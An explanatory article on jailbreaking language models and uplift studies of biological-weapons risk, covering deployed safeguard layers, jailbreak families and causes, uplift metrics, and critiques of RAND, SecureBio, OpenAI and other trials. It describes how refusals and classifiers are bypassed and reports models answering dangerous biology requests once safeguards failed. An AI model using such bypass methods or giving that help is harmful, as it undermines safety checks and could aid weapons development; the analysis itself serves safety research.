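# Jailbreaking, unfiltered models and what uplift studies show about deployed AI systems

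## What jailbreaking is and what an uplift study measures

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. A model that can help a graduate student work out why a virus culture failed can give the same help to someone with worse intentions. Developers therefore add safeguards meant to stop models from giving useful answers to dangerous requests. Jailbreaking means getting past those safeguards by choosing the right input. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants a language model and similar participants only the ordinary tools (usually the internet), then compare how well the two groups do the same task. Most published uplift studies concern biological weapons, and their participants write plans, answer technical questions or do harmless laboratory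 work that stands in for the dangerous kind.

The commercial version of a model refuses many of the questions an uplift study is about, so researchers either leave participants to get around the refusals or give them a version without some of the safeguards. The meaning of a result depends on which safeguards were in place. Following a single request through the system is the easiest way to see what those safeguards are.

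### One request through a deployed system

A person with little training in biology might ask a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published alongside the company's most capable released model, describes several layers of safeguards between that request and a useful answer.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests that belong to known routes towards a biological weapon, and some of the training examples are attempts to trick it. For subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology or genetic engineering, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a default of giving a general explanation without the detail a novice would need, so the person may well get an answer but be unable to use it in a laboratory.

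If the model does begin a useful answer, classifiers can still block it. These are separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. For Astra, a fast classifier checks every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content and passes whatever it flags to a slower model, which reads the response, matches it to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. If those numbers match a dangerous pattern, the system pauses the output while it runs another check. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

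Account monitoring is slower and covers multiple conversations. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to automated or human review. It may then block the account's requests more strictly, restrict its access to the model's biological capabilities, suspend it or ban it. In egregious cases, the company may also tell the police.

Finally, access limits determine which configuration each user gets. Vetted organisations in a programme called Trusted Access for Biology Research can get help with laboratory work that the general public cannot, although monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories stay blocked. Conversely, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. "The deployed system" therefore means the model with all the safeguards for a given user's level of access,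 and two users of the same product can get rather different systems.

OpenAI justifies relying on several imperfect layers of safeguards by hypothesising that a would-be attacker would need repeated help over many steps of a long project, tailored to what had just gone wrong. The company therefore worries less about one answer slipping past a layer than about a steady supply of them. Safeguards that each sometimes fail look tolerable in combination largely because of this assumption about what attackers need.

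### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer meant the safeguards to block. Much of the research literature uses a narrower definition. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which later work still uses to explain why jailbreaks succeed, defines one as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. OpenAI's system card describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that circumvent refusal training. Under both definitions, a jailbreak succeeds once the model itself complies, even though a classifier may block the answer before the user sees it and the user may lose the account the next day. OpenAI says that it runs its published jailbreak evaluations on the main model without the safeguards it uses in production.

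A model that answers a forbidden request has not necessarily given useful help. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases. They did not grade the on-topic responses for quality or accuracy, although they remarked that these often appeared informative. An attack success rate computed this way measures how often the model stopped refusing, but not whether its answers would have helped anybody. When outside testers find a jailbreak, OpenAI rates it first by how much forbidden content it unlocks, and then by how much it worsens the model's performance. A contorted input may make the model worse at the underlying task, and an uplift study would detect that loss, while a count of refusals would not.

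A universal jailbreak, which works across most requests in a forbidden field, matters much more than a narrower one because one skilled person can find it and many unskilled people can reuse it. For the kind of long project OpenAI has in mind, it is also more useful than a jailbreak that has to be reinvented for each question. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

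### Why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. Some jailbreaks exploit this by wording the prompt so that refusing would mean breaking an innocent-looking instruction or producing text that is very improbable given what came before. The model's training to follow instructions and predict text then works against its training to refuse.

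The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Developers train a model's general abilities on a vast and varied body of text, but its refusals on a much smaller one. The model can therefore read some kinds of input, such as an unusual encoding, that never came up in its refusal training, and it answers them as it would anything else.

To test the idea, the researchers built jailbreaks on each principle and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system to find its faults) and, for the best attacks, a further 317 that nobody had looked at while designing them. The new attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red-teaming, which earlier safety work had set out to deal with. The researchers also altered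 the attacks to see whether the proposed mechanism explained their success. When they inverted the instructions in one competing-objectives jailbreak, GPT-4 once again gave no forbidden answers to any request in the set.

Those success rates are from 2023 and don't measure how vulnerable the models on sale now are, but the explanation for them is still in use. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by the same two causes, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports experimental support for mismatched generalisation. But the explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one and describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

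The remedy has changed. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not help, because a larger model still has competing objectives and may acquire new abilities faster than its safety training can cover them. They called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. OpenAI now uses other models to write jailbreaks and trains Astra against them. Its tests include jailbreaks from an attacker model whose output it kept out of the training data. If mismatched generalisation is a matter of coverage, this is roughly the right remedy, and a held-out attacker is the right sort of test. The diagnosis applies only partly to classifiers. A classifier does not have to be helpful, so it does not have the same competing objectives, but if it is much worse at interpreting text than the model it guards, an attacker can look for an input that the model can interpret and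 the classifier cannot.

### The broad families

Researchers have not agreed on one classification of jailbreaks. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating attacks, uses five types, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) uses seven families, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness, uses four categories. They differ largely because some sort attacks by how the text acts on the model and others by how the attacker found it. Sorted by how the text acts, jailbreaks fall into six main families. Role play and fiction place the forbidden request inside a story or give the model a character to play. Persuasion supplies a reason why answering would be legitimate, such as education or research. Goal conflict sets the model's instructions against its refusals, as in the first of Wei and colleagues' causes. Obfuscation disguises the request through an encoding, another language or roundabout wording.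 Overload buries the request among so many other demands that the model does not refuse. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, moving gradually toward the forbidden content.

Attackers write some jailbreaks by hand, use a second language model to write and refine others, and find others through a search guided by numerical signals from the target model. This kind of search can require access to the model's internals. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has that access, but a customer of a commercial chatbot does not. A high success rate for a method that needs this access is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do to a hosted product.

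### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

A successful jailbreak shows that a model will produce forbidden output, but not whether that output helps the person who obtains it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They recommend that any study include at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search (the control arm), the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-alone condition is meant to detect cases in which participants merely copy what the model would have produced unaided.

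Uplift compares performance in the control arm (H) with performance with the model (HAI). Researchers can report it as a difference, HAI − H, or as a ratio, U = HAI / H. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which Anthropic has also used. A ratio of 1 means no gain, and a ratio of 5 means that people with the model did five times as well as those in the control arm.

The ratio and the difference can give very different impressions of the same result. If 2 people in 1,000 succeed at a hard task with the internet alone and 10 in 1,000 succeed with a model, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 0.8 percentage points, or 8 extra successes. If 400 in 1,000 succeed at an easier task without the model and 600 with it, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 20 percentage points, or 200 extra successes. Neither measure is enough to judge the risk, which also depends on how much harm each success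 could do. Eight more successes at the hard task would be a catastrophe if each could start an epidemic, while 200 more people able to do something fairly harmless would not. But a reader who hears "five times" and pictures the average novice succeeding at the hard task is mistaken, since 990 in every 1,000 still fail.

Low base rates also make measurements unreliable. If a trial of the hard task had 25 people in each arm, as in an early OpenAI study that Vaccaro and colleagues list, there would be about a 74% chance that nobody in either arm succeeded, and the trial would miss a real fivefold ratio. If only the control arm scores zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating that result as a sign of a novel capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. This is sensible where people could not do the task without the model, but a small control arm can also score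 zero by bad luck, and readers cannot distinguish the two cases from the ratio alone.

Because outright successes are rare, researchers often score partial progress on a scale. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that the ratio of the average score with the model to the average score without it can be compared across tasks measured in different ways, because it has no units. That seems too hopeful, since the ratio means little without the two scores behind it. If the average score rises from 20 to 40, the ratio is 2. If the scale also gives 20 points for easy steps that every participant completes, the same improvement runs from 40 to 60, and the ratio is 1.5. The control arm's score also limits how high the ratio can go. If that arm already earns a quarter of the available marks, the ratio cannot exceed 4, however good the model is, so that task could never reach the threshold of 5 that Vaccaro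 and colleagues offer as an example of a worrying effect.

### Marginal risk

The control arm matters because dangerous information existed before chatbots did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses "marginal risk" to mean the increase in risk from an AI system relative to the tools people already have. It illustrates the problem of lacking a baseline with a 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how one might cause a pandemic. The students got a long way, but the exercise could not show how far they would have got with a search engine.

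Uplift and marginal risk are different quantities, although writers sometimes conflate them. Uplift is a gain on the task that the researchers set. Marginal risk concerns harm in the world, which also depends on whether an attacker has the materials, equipment, hands-on skill and means of releasing the result. If a model doubles the quality of people's plans but all of them then fail in the laboratory for lack of practice, uplift in planning is large but marginal risk is close to zero. Peppin and colleagues concluded from studies up to late 2024 that the models then available did not pose an immediate risk. Models have advanced a long way since. But Peppin and colleagues also objected to treating a planning score as a probability of attack, and that objection applies to any model.

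The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. Vaccaro and colleagues count documents, search engines and commodity software among the existing tools. Once capable older models are freely available, they arguably belong on the list too. If they are included, a new model will show less uplift over them than over a web search, even though the total help available has grown.

### Five versions of one model

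The word "unfiltered" can refer to any version of a model with one or more safeguards removed. These versions differ in which safeguards remain and which users' situation they resemble. The table lists the five conditions under which a person may use a model or a study may test one.

| Access condition | Safeguards that remain | Whom it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Public model as shipped | All those for the user's level of access | An ordinary user, or an ill-intentioned one who takes no for an answer |
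| Public model jailbroken by its user | All are still running; the user gets past some of them on some requests and risks losing the account | Someone with skill and patience, or with a universal jailbreak that another person found |
| Classifiers off | Refusal training | A tester with special access, or a user who has found a way round the screening but still has to deal with refusals |
| Helpful-only | No refusal training, and in most capability tests no classifiers either | The developer's own staff, a thief who has stolen such a version, or, as an upper limit, a user with a flawless jailbreak |
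| Adversarially fine-tuned | None that the person doing the training cannot remove, if that person holds the weights | Someone with an open-weight or stolen model, and with the data, computing power and know-how to retrain it |

A helpful-only model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions and not to refuse. It is trained differently from the public model and does not necessarily score higher. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, but the helpful-only version scored slightly higher on a test about how viruses enter cells. Adversarial fine-tuning may add skill in a dangerous field as well as remove refusals. The blog post *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"* by yongzx cites 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, which found that further training on harmless data can also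 accidentally break a model's refusals.

The differences show up when a developer tests two versions of a model on the same thing. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of being able to run an autonomous influence campaign, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse such tasks. The first result is about ability and the second is about willingness, so neither can replace the other. If Anthropic had tested only the fully trained model, a refusal would have hidden whether the model was capable of the task. Loose wording can make it unclear which version a result comes from. For example, Anthropic has described the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.8 "when operating without safeguards", which on its own could mean either a model with its classifiers off or a helpful-only model.

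Even a single evaluator may test several versions of one model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra for OpenAI using a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two safeguarded configurations. It ran the capability tests with the production classifiers off. Its main scores for biological knowledge came from the pre-release checkpoint and excluded questions that the model refused.

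Testing this way makes sense because refusals lower a model's score without reducing its knowledge. To measure the most harm a model could enable, a developer has to remove the refusals, and has to do so before release, when the safeguards may still be changing. As a result, much of the evidence on uplift comes from classifiers-off and helpful-only models that the public cannot get, while the person asking about the virus is using the released model. How much of the measured uplift would reach that person depends on how well the released model's safeguards hold and how hard the person tries to get around them.

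## Studies in which participants had to get past a public model's refusals

The most direct way to find out how much help an ordinary user gets from a public model is to give people the model and leave them to deal with its refusals. Three studies have done this. The first study's results alarmed its researchers, the second found no effect and the third found a large one, but the studies used models from different years, set different tasks and recruited different kinds of people. The published summaries make the effect of refusals on each result seem clearer than it is.

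### An hour with the chatbots of 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors without graduate training in science split into three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The groups could use GPT-4 (for up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models, as well as search engines on their own devices.

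Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that scientists regard as possible pandemic threats, outlined how laboratories make such viruses from synthetic DNA and pointed the students to published protocols. They also suggested that someone without the skills could pay a contract laboratory to do the work, and one group obtained advice on evading the checks that some DNA suppliers run on orders. Soice and colleagues thought that an expert would have picked the same viruses and protocols, although the chatbots missed a requirement for making one of the viruses. The researchers did not think that chatbots could yet reliably take a novice all the way to a pandemic. They attributed this mainly to the shortage of published information about which viruses would cause one, and much less to the models' safeguards or limited abilities.

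Jailbreaking played a fairly small part, since the chatbots gave most of their answers without it. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with jailbreaks they found through a web search, or just by claiming a beneficial purpose. The third group presented all its questions as worries about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

That third group is hard to account for when safeguards are measured by counting refusals. If the developers meant to block those answers, the group's framing was a persuasive jailbreak, and the students got past the safeguard without ever seeing it. A count of refusals would not distinguish them from people who had asked only harmless questions. Soice and colleagues also did not report which chatbot gave which answer, and only some of the chatbots had been trained to withhold harmful information. An answer given without a refusal may have come from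 GPT-4 despite its refusal training, or from an open-source model that had none.

The exercise also had no control arm, which Peppin and colleagues criticized. The students used search engines as well, so even within a group nobody can separate what they learned from a chatbot from what they looked up. They had also heard experts lecture on biological risk earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limitations, calling their work a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment. They based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The exercise is decent evidence that the public chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with novices and that their refusals were easy to get past.

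### RAND's comparison of attack plans

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, ran a study with a control arm. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised 45 researchers into 15 teams of three, who played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. The main comparison covered 12 of those teams and four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the researchers called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Assignment was random. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

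Mouton and colleagues did not name the two models, which were available in summer 2023, and did not test any version without guardrails. Every team received a briefing packet with a two-page introduction to working with an AI assistant. It included guidance on jailbreaking and on setting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. RAND also suggested that each team include someone with experience of language models. The participants were therefore better equipped to get past refusals than someone using a chatbot for the first time.

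Eight judges scored the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four rated whether the biology would work (B), and four rated whether the operation would (O). The judges who gave a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and everyone then scored it again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score, V = √(B × O), which penalizes plans with a very low rating on either one. Ratings of 3 and 3 give a viability of 3, while ratings of 5 and 1, which have the same ordinary average, give only 2.2.

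The table shows the average scores, with the difference from the internet-only teams and its p-value in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model made no difference.

| Average score (1 to 9) | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (+0.12, p = 0.87) | 2.96 (−0.56, p = 0.25) |
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (−0.50, p = 0.68) | 3.13 (−1.00, p = 0.22) |
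| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (+0.88, p = 0.14) | 2.81 (−0.25, p = 0.56) |

Across both models, teams with a model averaged 3.30 on viability, 0.22 points below teams without one (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" range begins.

With only four teams in each condition, this result rules out only large effects. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and that they would have needed ten times the sample to detect one of 0.22. A full point is more than a quarter of the baseline score of 3.52, so a model could have made plans noticeably better without the study detecting it. Scores also varied for reasons unrelated to the models. In the internet-only condition they ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, and the lowest-scoring team had spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

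### What the teams said about refusals

The two models seem to have been unhelpful in different ways. LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and the teams using it went back to the internet. One team said the model was "really hard to jailbreak". Another got some information when a jailbreak worked but had more success with ordinary searches, and a third ended up using Google by default. The remaining LLM A team complained less about refusals and said the model saved time but offered nothing beyond what was already in the literature.

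LLM B answered more readily. One team using it said that they could "easily get around its safeguards", and another said that it sometimes took four or five attempts but the model would eventually answer. The teams complained more about quality and speed, saying that the answers needed checking and the useful parts came in small pieces. One team suspected that the model had slowed it down. The team most satisfied with getting what it needed from LLM B received the lowest viability score of the 12.

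RAND added a team of people skilled in jailbreaking after noticing that the other teams were having trouble getting useful help. Its members lacked either biological or operational experience, and they used LLM B on the third scenario. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only team on the same scenario. On its face, this suggests that refusals had been holding the other teams back.

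Mouton and colleagues, however, concluded from the chat logs and conversations with the team that its jailbreaking skill had not influenced its performance. They attributed its good biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature, and found that it did not rely on the model or on jailbreaks for the central tactics of its plan. The score is also less certain because the team started and finished late. Only four judges rated the plan, and it never went through the formal discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. Subtracting 0.50 would leave 4.74, below the 5.11 that one of the LLM A teams achieved but still well above the score of the internet-only team on the same scenario.

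RAND's explanation is plausible, but one team's results are weak evidence about jailbreaking skill in general. This team also used LLM B, whose safeguards other teams were already getting past without much trouble. Assigning the jailbreakers to LLM A, where refusals were the main complaint, would have been a much better test of whether the refusals were blocking access to useful knowledge.

### Knowledge or refusals?

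Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack lay beyond the capability of the models available in summer 2023. For LLM A, the evidence hardly supports any claim about capability. If a model refuses the detailed questions, a plan written with its help will resemble one written without it, however much information the model could have provided. The researchers also reviewed the conversations and found no output that gave the teams a critical piece of information. But the conversations contain only the answers LLM A gave, so the review can show that those answers were not much use, but not what the refused answers would have contained.

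The LLM B results are better evidence of limited ability, because those teams got answers and still did no better. But safeguards still slowed them, and Mouton and colleagues said they could not settle on an explanation for the lower scores. They also acknowledged that the participants may not have represented real attackers well and that the task may be very hard. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that two models from 2023, with their safeguards on, did not give well-prepared teams a large advantage in planning, which is narrower than the conclusion RAND drew.

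The RAND study does not support any conclusion about uplift for novices. Its two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 with LLM A and 1.25 with LLM B, both among the three lowest of the 15 scores. No comparable team worked with the internet alone, so these scores cannot show whether the models helped a little, had no effect or made things worse.

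Mouton and colleagues wrote in the full RAND report that their results could not disprove the existence of a risk. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion, including Walsh (2024), who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had concluded in January 2024 that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

Researchers at the same institute have since argued nearly the opposite about later models. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three 2024 models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and reported that all of them gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user. This does not overturn the earlier result, because the models were newer and the evidence came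 from the researchers' own dialogues, with no comparison between people with and without a model. But it weakens any assumption that a public model's safeguards would prevent it from revealing such knowledge.

### Novices with the models of mid-2025

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) again tested novices, but with much stronger models. Most of its authors worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for language models. "In silico" means that participants did everything at a computer. The eight task sets included multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, coding tasks and a virology design exercise that took up to 13 hours.

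The 57 participants all described themselves as novices in biology. Ten, mostly from outside the sciences, alternated between tasks with language models and tasks without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding or design task in a single condition. The control arm had ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. Participants in the other arm could switch freely between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. Claude Opus 4 was added partway through.

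The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control arm (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio and not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of getting it right. Zhang and colleagues estimated accuracy in the control arm at about 5%, which corresponds to odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, in line with the "over 17%" they reported. Accuracy with models was therefore about 3.5 times that of the control arm, a difference of about 12 or 13 percentage points, and novices with the best public models of the time still got more than four in five answers wrong.

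The results behind that average varied widely. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers faults in laboratory work, the novices' average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, and on a similar test about human pathogens it rose from 0.104 to 0.413. Both of the higher scores exceeded those of human experts working without models (0.222 and 0.310), although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to 90. On one coding task the score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, while on another nobody in either arm scored above zero.

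The study has weaknesses that could exaggerate the gap. Participants knew which arm they were in, and most of those who did the written tasks were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues cite this pay arrangement as a reason to think that nobody cheated, but it also gave people in the control arm little reason to persevere with hard questions. Some participants may not have been novices, since one note from the control arm mentions the writer's past work in a wet lab. None of this seems likely to fully explain a difference as large as the one on the virology tests.

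### Where the 89.6% comes from

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their summary that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Participants were not asked about this directly. After each task, they wrote at least a paragraph of reflections. The suggested topics included moments when they felt stuck and times when a model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not refusals or safeguards. A language model then read these reflections and labelled anyone who described struggling with safety filters. It applied that label to 10.4% of the group with models, and the 89.6% is everyone else in that group.

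So the figure measures how many people did not mention trouble with safeguards. The percentages for the group with models also fit 77 records (69 out of 77 is 89.6%), which is more than the 57 people who took part, so some people are probably counted more than once. A separate label, "LLM refusal", appears for 24.7% of the group with models and 22.1% of the control arm, even though the control arm had no models. Either the label means something other than a refusal by a model or the labelling is unreliable.

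Even an accurate report of little trouble with refusals could have several explanations. Some participants may have been good at jailbreaking, and Zhang and colleagues said that theirs included expert red teamers. Others may have switched models after a refusal and not thought it worth recording. Others may never have asked for anything that a developer intended to block. Many of the questions were about troubleshooting ordinary laboratory work, which has many legitimate uses, so answering them does not necessarily mean that a model's safeguards failed.

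The reports of ease support the claim that safeguards did not hinder participants much on most of these tasks. The accuracy gains came from models with refusal training still in place, so participants obtained the extra help despite that training. If skill at the tasks would also help an attacker, some of the uplift was available to the public in mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that current safeguards hardly mitigate dangerous use in realistic situations. Testing that conclusion would require examining what happened when novices asked for plainly dangerous help and were refused, and the study did not isolate those cases.

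The clearest evidence about refusals comes from tests of models without participants. Zhang and colleagues also gave their longest task set, which involved designing a novel biological agent, to four models on their own, ten times for each part. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. On this task set, novices with models did no better than the control arm (0.534 against 0.582).

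Refusals may have contributed to the lack of uplift on the most dangerous task, but Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation. They had given both arms the key scientific paper, which removed much of the searching that a model would have helped with. The human participants' instructions also left out a required section by mistake. Because refusals were scored as zero, the model-alone score partly measures how often the model refused rather than how well it could do the task.

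Refusals were probably not the main reason that novices using models scored lower than a model working alone. On a test of molecular biology, the novices averaged 0.253, while the model alone reached 0.492. On another set of laboratory research questions, the figures were 0.422 and 0.605. The model alone had answered the questions in both cases, so the gap presumably came from how the novices used the models. They may have asked badly or failed to recognise a good answer, and better elicitation might have raised their scores without any more jailbreaking.

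### The real obstacle and the confounded result

Participants who face refusals meet the same obstacle as a member of the public trying to get at a model's knowledge. They may waste hours on it or be tempted to give up and use a search engine, as LLM A's users did. Neither a test of the model alone nor a trial with a version that never refuses can measure these effects. The studies did not fully reproduce real conditions, since RAND's teams used a custom chat interface on a protected network and Zhang and colleagues' participants used a shared research tool. Participants in both studies had permission to ask alarming questions, so they had less reason than a real attacker to fear that a company would close their account or call the police.

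The disadvantage of this design is that the final score mixes the model's knowledge, the strength of its safeguards and the user's skill at getting past them. Suppose an attack plan depends on 20 answers that are hard to find online. One model has learned 16 of them but refuses to give 12 of those, while a second has learned only four and refuses nothing. A user who cannot jailbreak gets four answers from either model, so an uplift study with such users would rate the two as equal. A user who can overcome half of the refusals gets ten answers from the first model and four from the second. The apparent danger of the first model therefore depends on how skilled the study's participants are at jailbreaking.

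The change from RAND's null result to Zhang and colleagues' large gain therefore does not by itself show how much the models' knowledge grew in two years. The later models certainly had more knowledge, but the tasks, the participants and quite possibly the strictness of the refusals had also changed. Researchers could separate these influences by adding a third arm that uses a version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI partly did this in its 2024 trial by supplying such a version. Researchers could also use the conversation logs to count refusals and the attempts it took to get past each one. RAND and Zhang and colleagues both kept logs, but neither published such a count. Without one, a null result could come from either of the two models in the example, which pose very different risks. If someone shared a universal jailbreak, users could get all 16 answers from the first model but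 still only four from the second.

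## Planning and knowledge trials that supplied a model without refusals

If researchers removed the refusals from both models in that example, an uplift study could distinguish them. This is the main reason evaluators began giving participants an unfiltered version of the model.

People also differ in how well they jailbreak. Most of these trials have between six and 25 people in each arm, so two or three skilled jailbreakers could shift an average that is meant to measure the model's effect. In the trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), about half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the biology experts did. OpenAI gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, partly so they would not need to know any jailbreaks.

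Scores from a trial that supplied a model without refusals measure the help available to someone once the safeguards have failed. Some developers have been vague about which version they supplied, so even that interpretation is uncertain.

### Two versions of Llama 2 side by side

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave participants both kinds of model at once. They recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose that virus because it had killed tens of millions of people but would probably not cause a severe pandemic now, since its descendants have left most people with some immunity. Participants spent one to three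 hours questioning two versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta whose weights anyone could download.

The researchers' "Base" version was Meta's ordinary chat model with its refusal training intact. The "Spicy" version was a Llama 2 model that outside developers had retrained to answer without regard to ethics or consequences. Gopal and colleagues then trained it further on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve its answers, so the two versions differed mainly in how readily they answered.

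Participants had to state a malicious purpose openly in their questions, so that even a weakly safeguarded model would refuse. Gopal and colleagues wanted the Base model's refusals to stand in for those of a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the rule strictly. The Base model rejected almost all the openly malicious requests, and after one refusal it often rejected later questions that were not openly malicious. Spicy nearly always tried to answer, though often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful than the Base model.

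The researchers judged the answers by comparing the chat logs with a private checklist they wrote of the key information for several routes to the virus. No participant collected everything needed for any route, although one came very close. The researchers then asked Spicy for the items participants had missed and found that it could supply all of them. They reported that the Base model could do the same, but only after laborious jailbreaking.

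This is good evidence that the refusals hid knowledge the model had. An uplift study that used only the Base model and the same openly malicious questions would have found very little help, and its researchers might have concluded that Llama 2 had little of this knowledge. The retraining that removed the refusals and produced Spicy cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that training a model like Llama 2 from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million in rented computing power.

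The pairing is much weaker evidence about people. Participants used both models together, could build their next question on either model's answer, and could search the web for papers. One used Spicy's advice to get past the Base model's refusals. It is therefore unknown how well a person would have done with the Base model alone. Openly malicious questions also make refusals look more effective than they would be against a dishonest user. In the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, the group that presented its questions as worries about laboratory accidents met no refusals.

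The study also had no internet-only arm, so it could not measure uplift over a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants could have found the same information elsewhere. They replied that a model makes the task easier by explaining difficult material and gathering it in one place, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. That is plausible, but a control arm can measure ease too. A group with only a search engine would have shown whether the models saved time. It is not obvious that they did, because participants wasted a lot of time on invented citations and false facts. A few months later, OpenAI ran a study with a control arm and found that access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to time taken or perceived difficulty.

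### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task covered a different process and a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon.

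Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, and all but two finished. An expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out). This expert did not know which arm the answer came from. A second expert checked the scores. Because an early mistake can ruin everything after it, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy credit for the more advanced steps in that part of the task.

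| Group | Model in the treatment arm | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | Research-only GPT-4, which did not refuse | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 50 students | Standard GPT-4, with its refusals | 0.25 | 0.41 |

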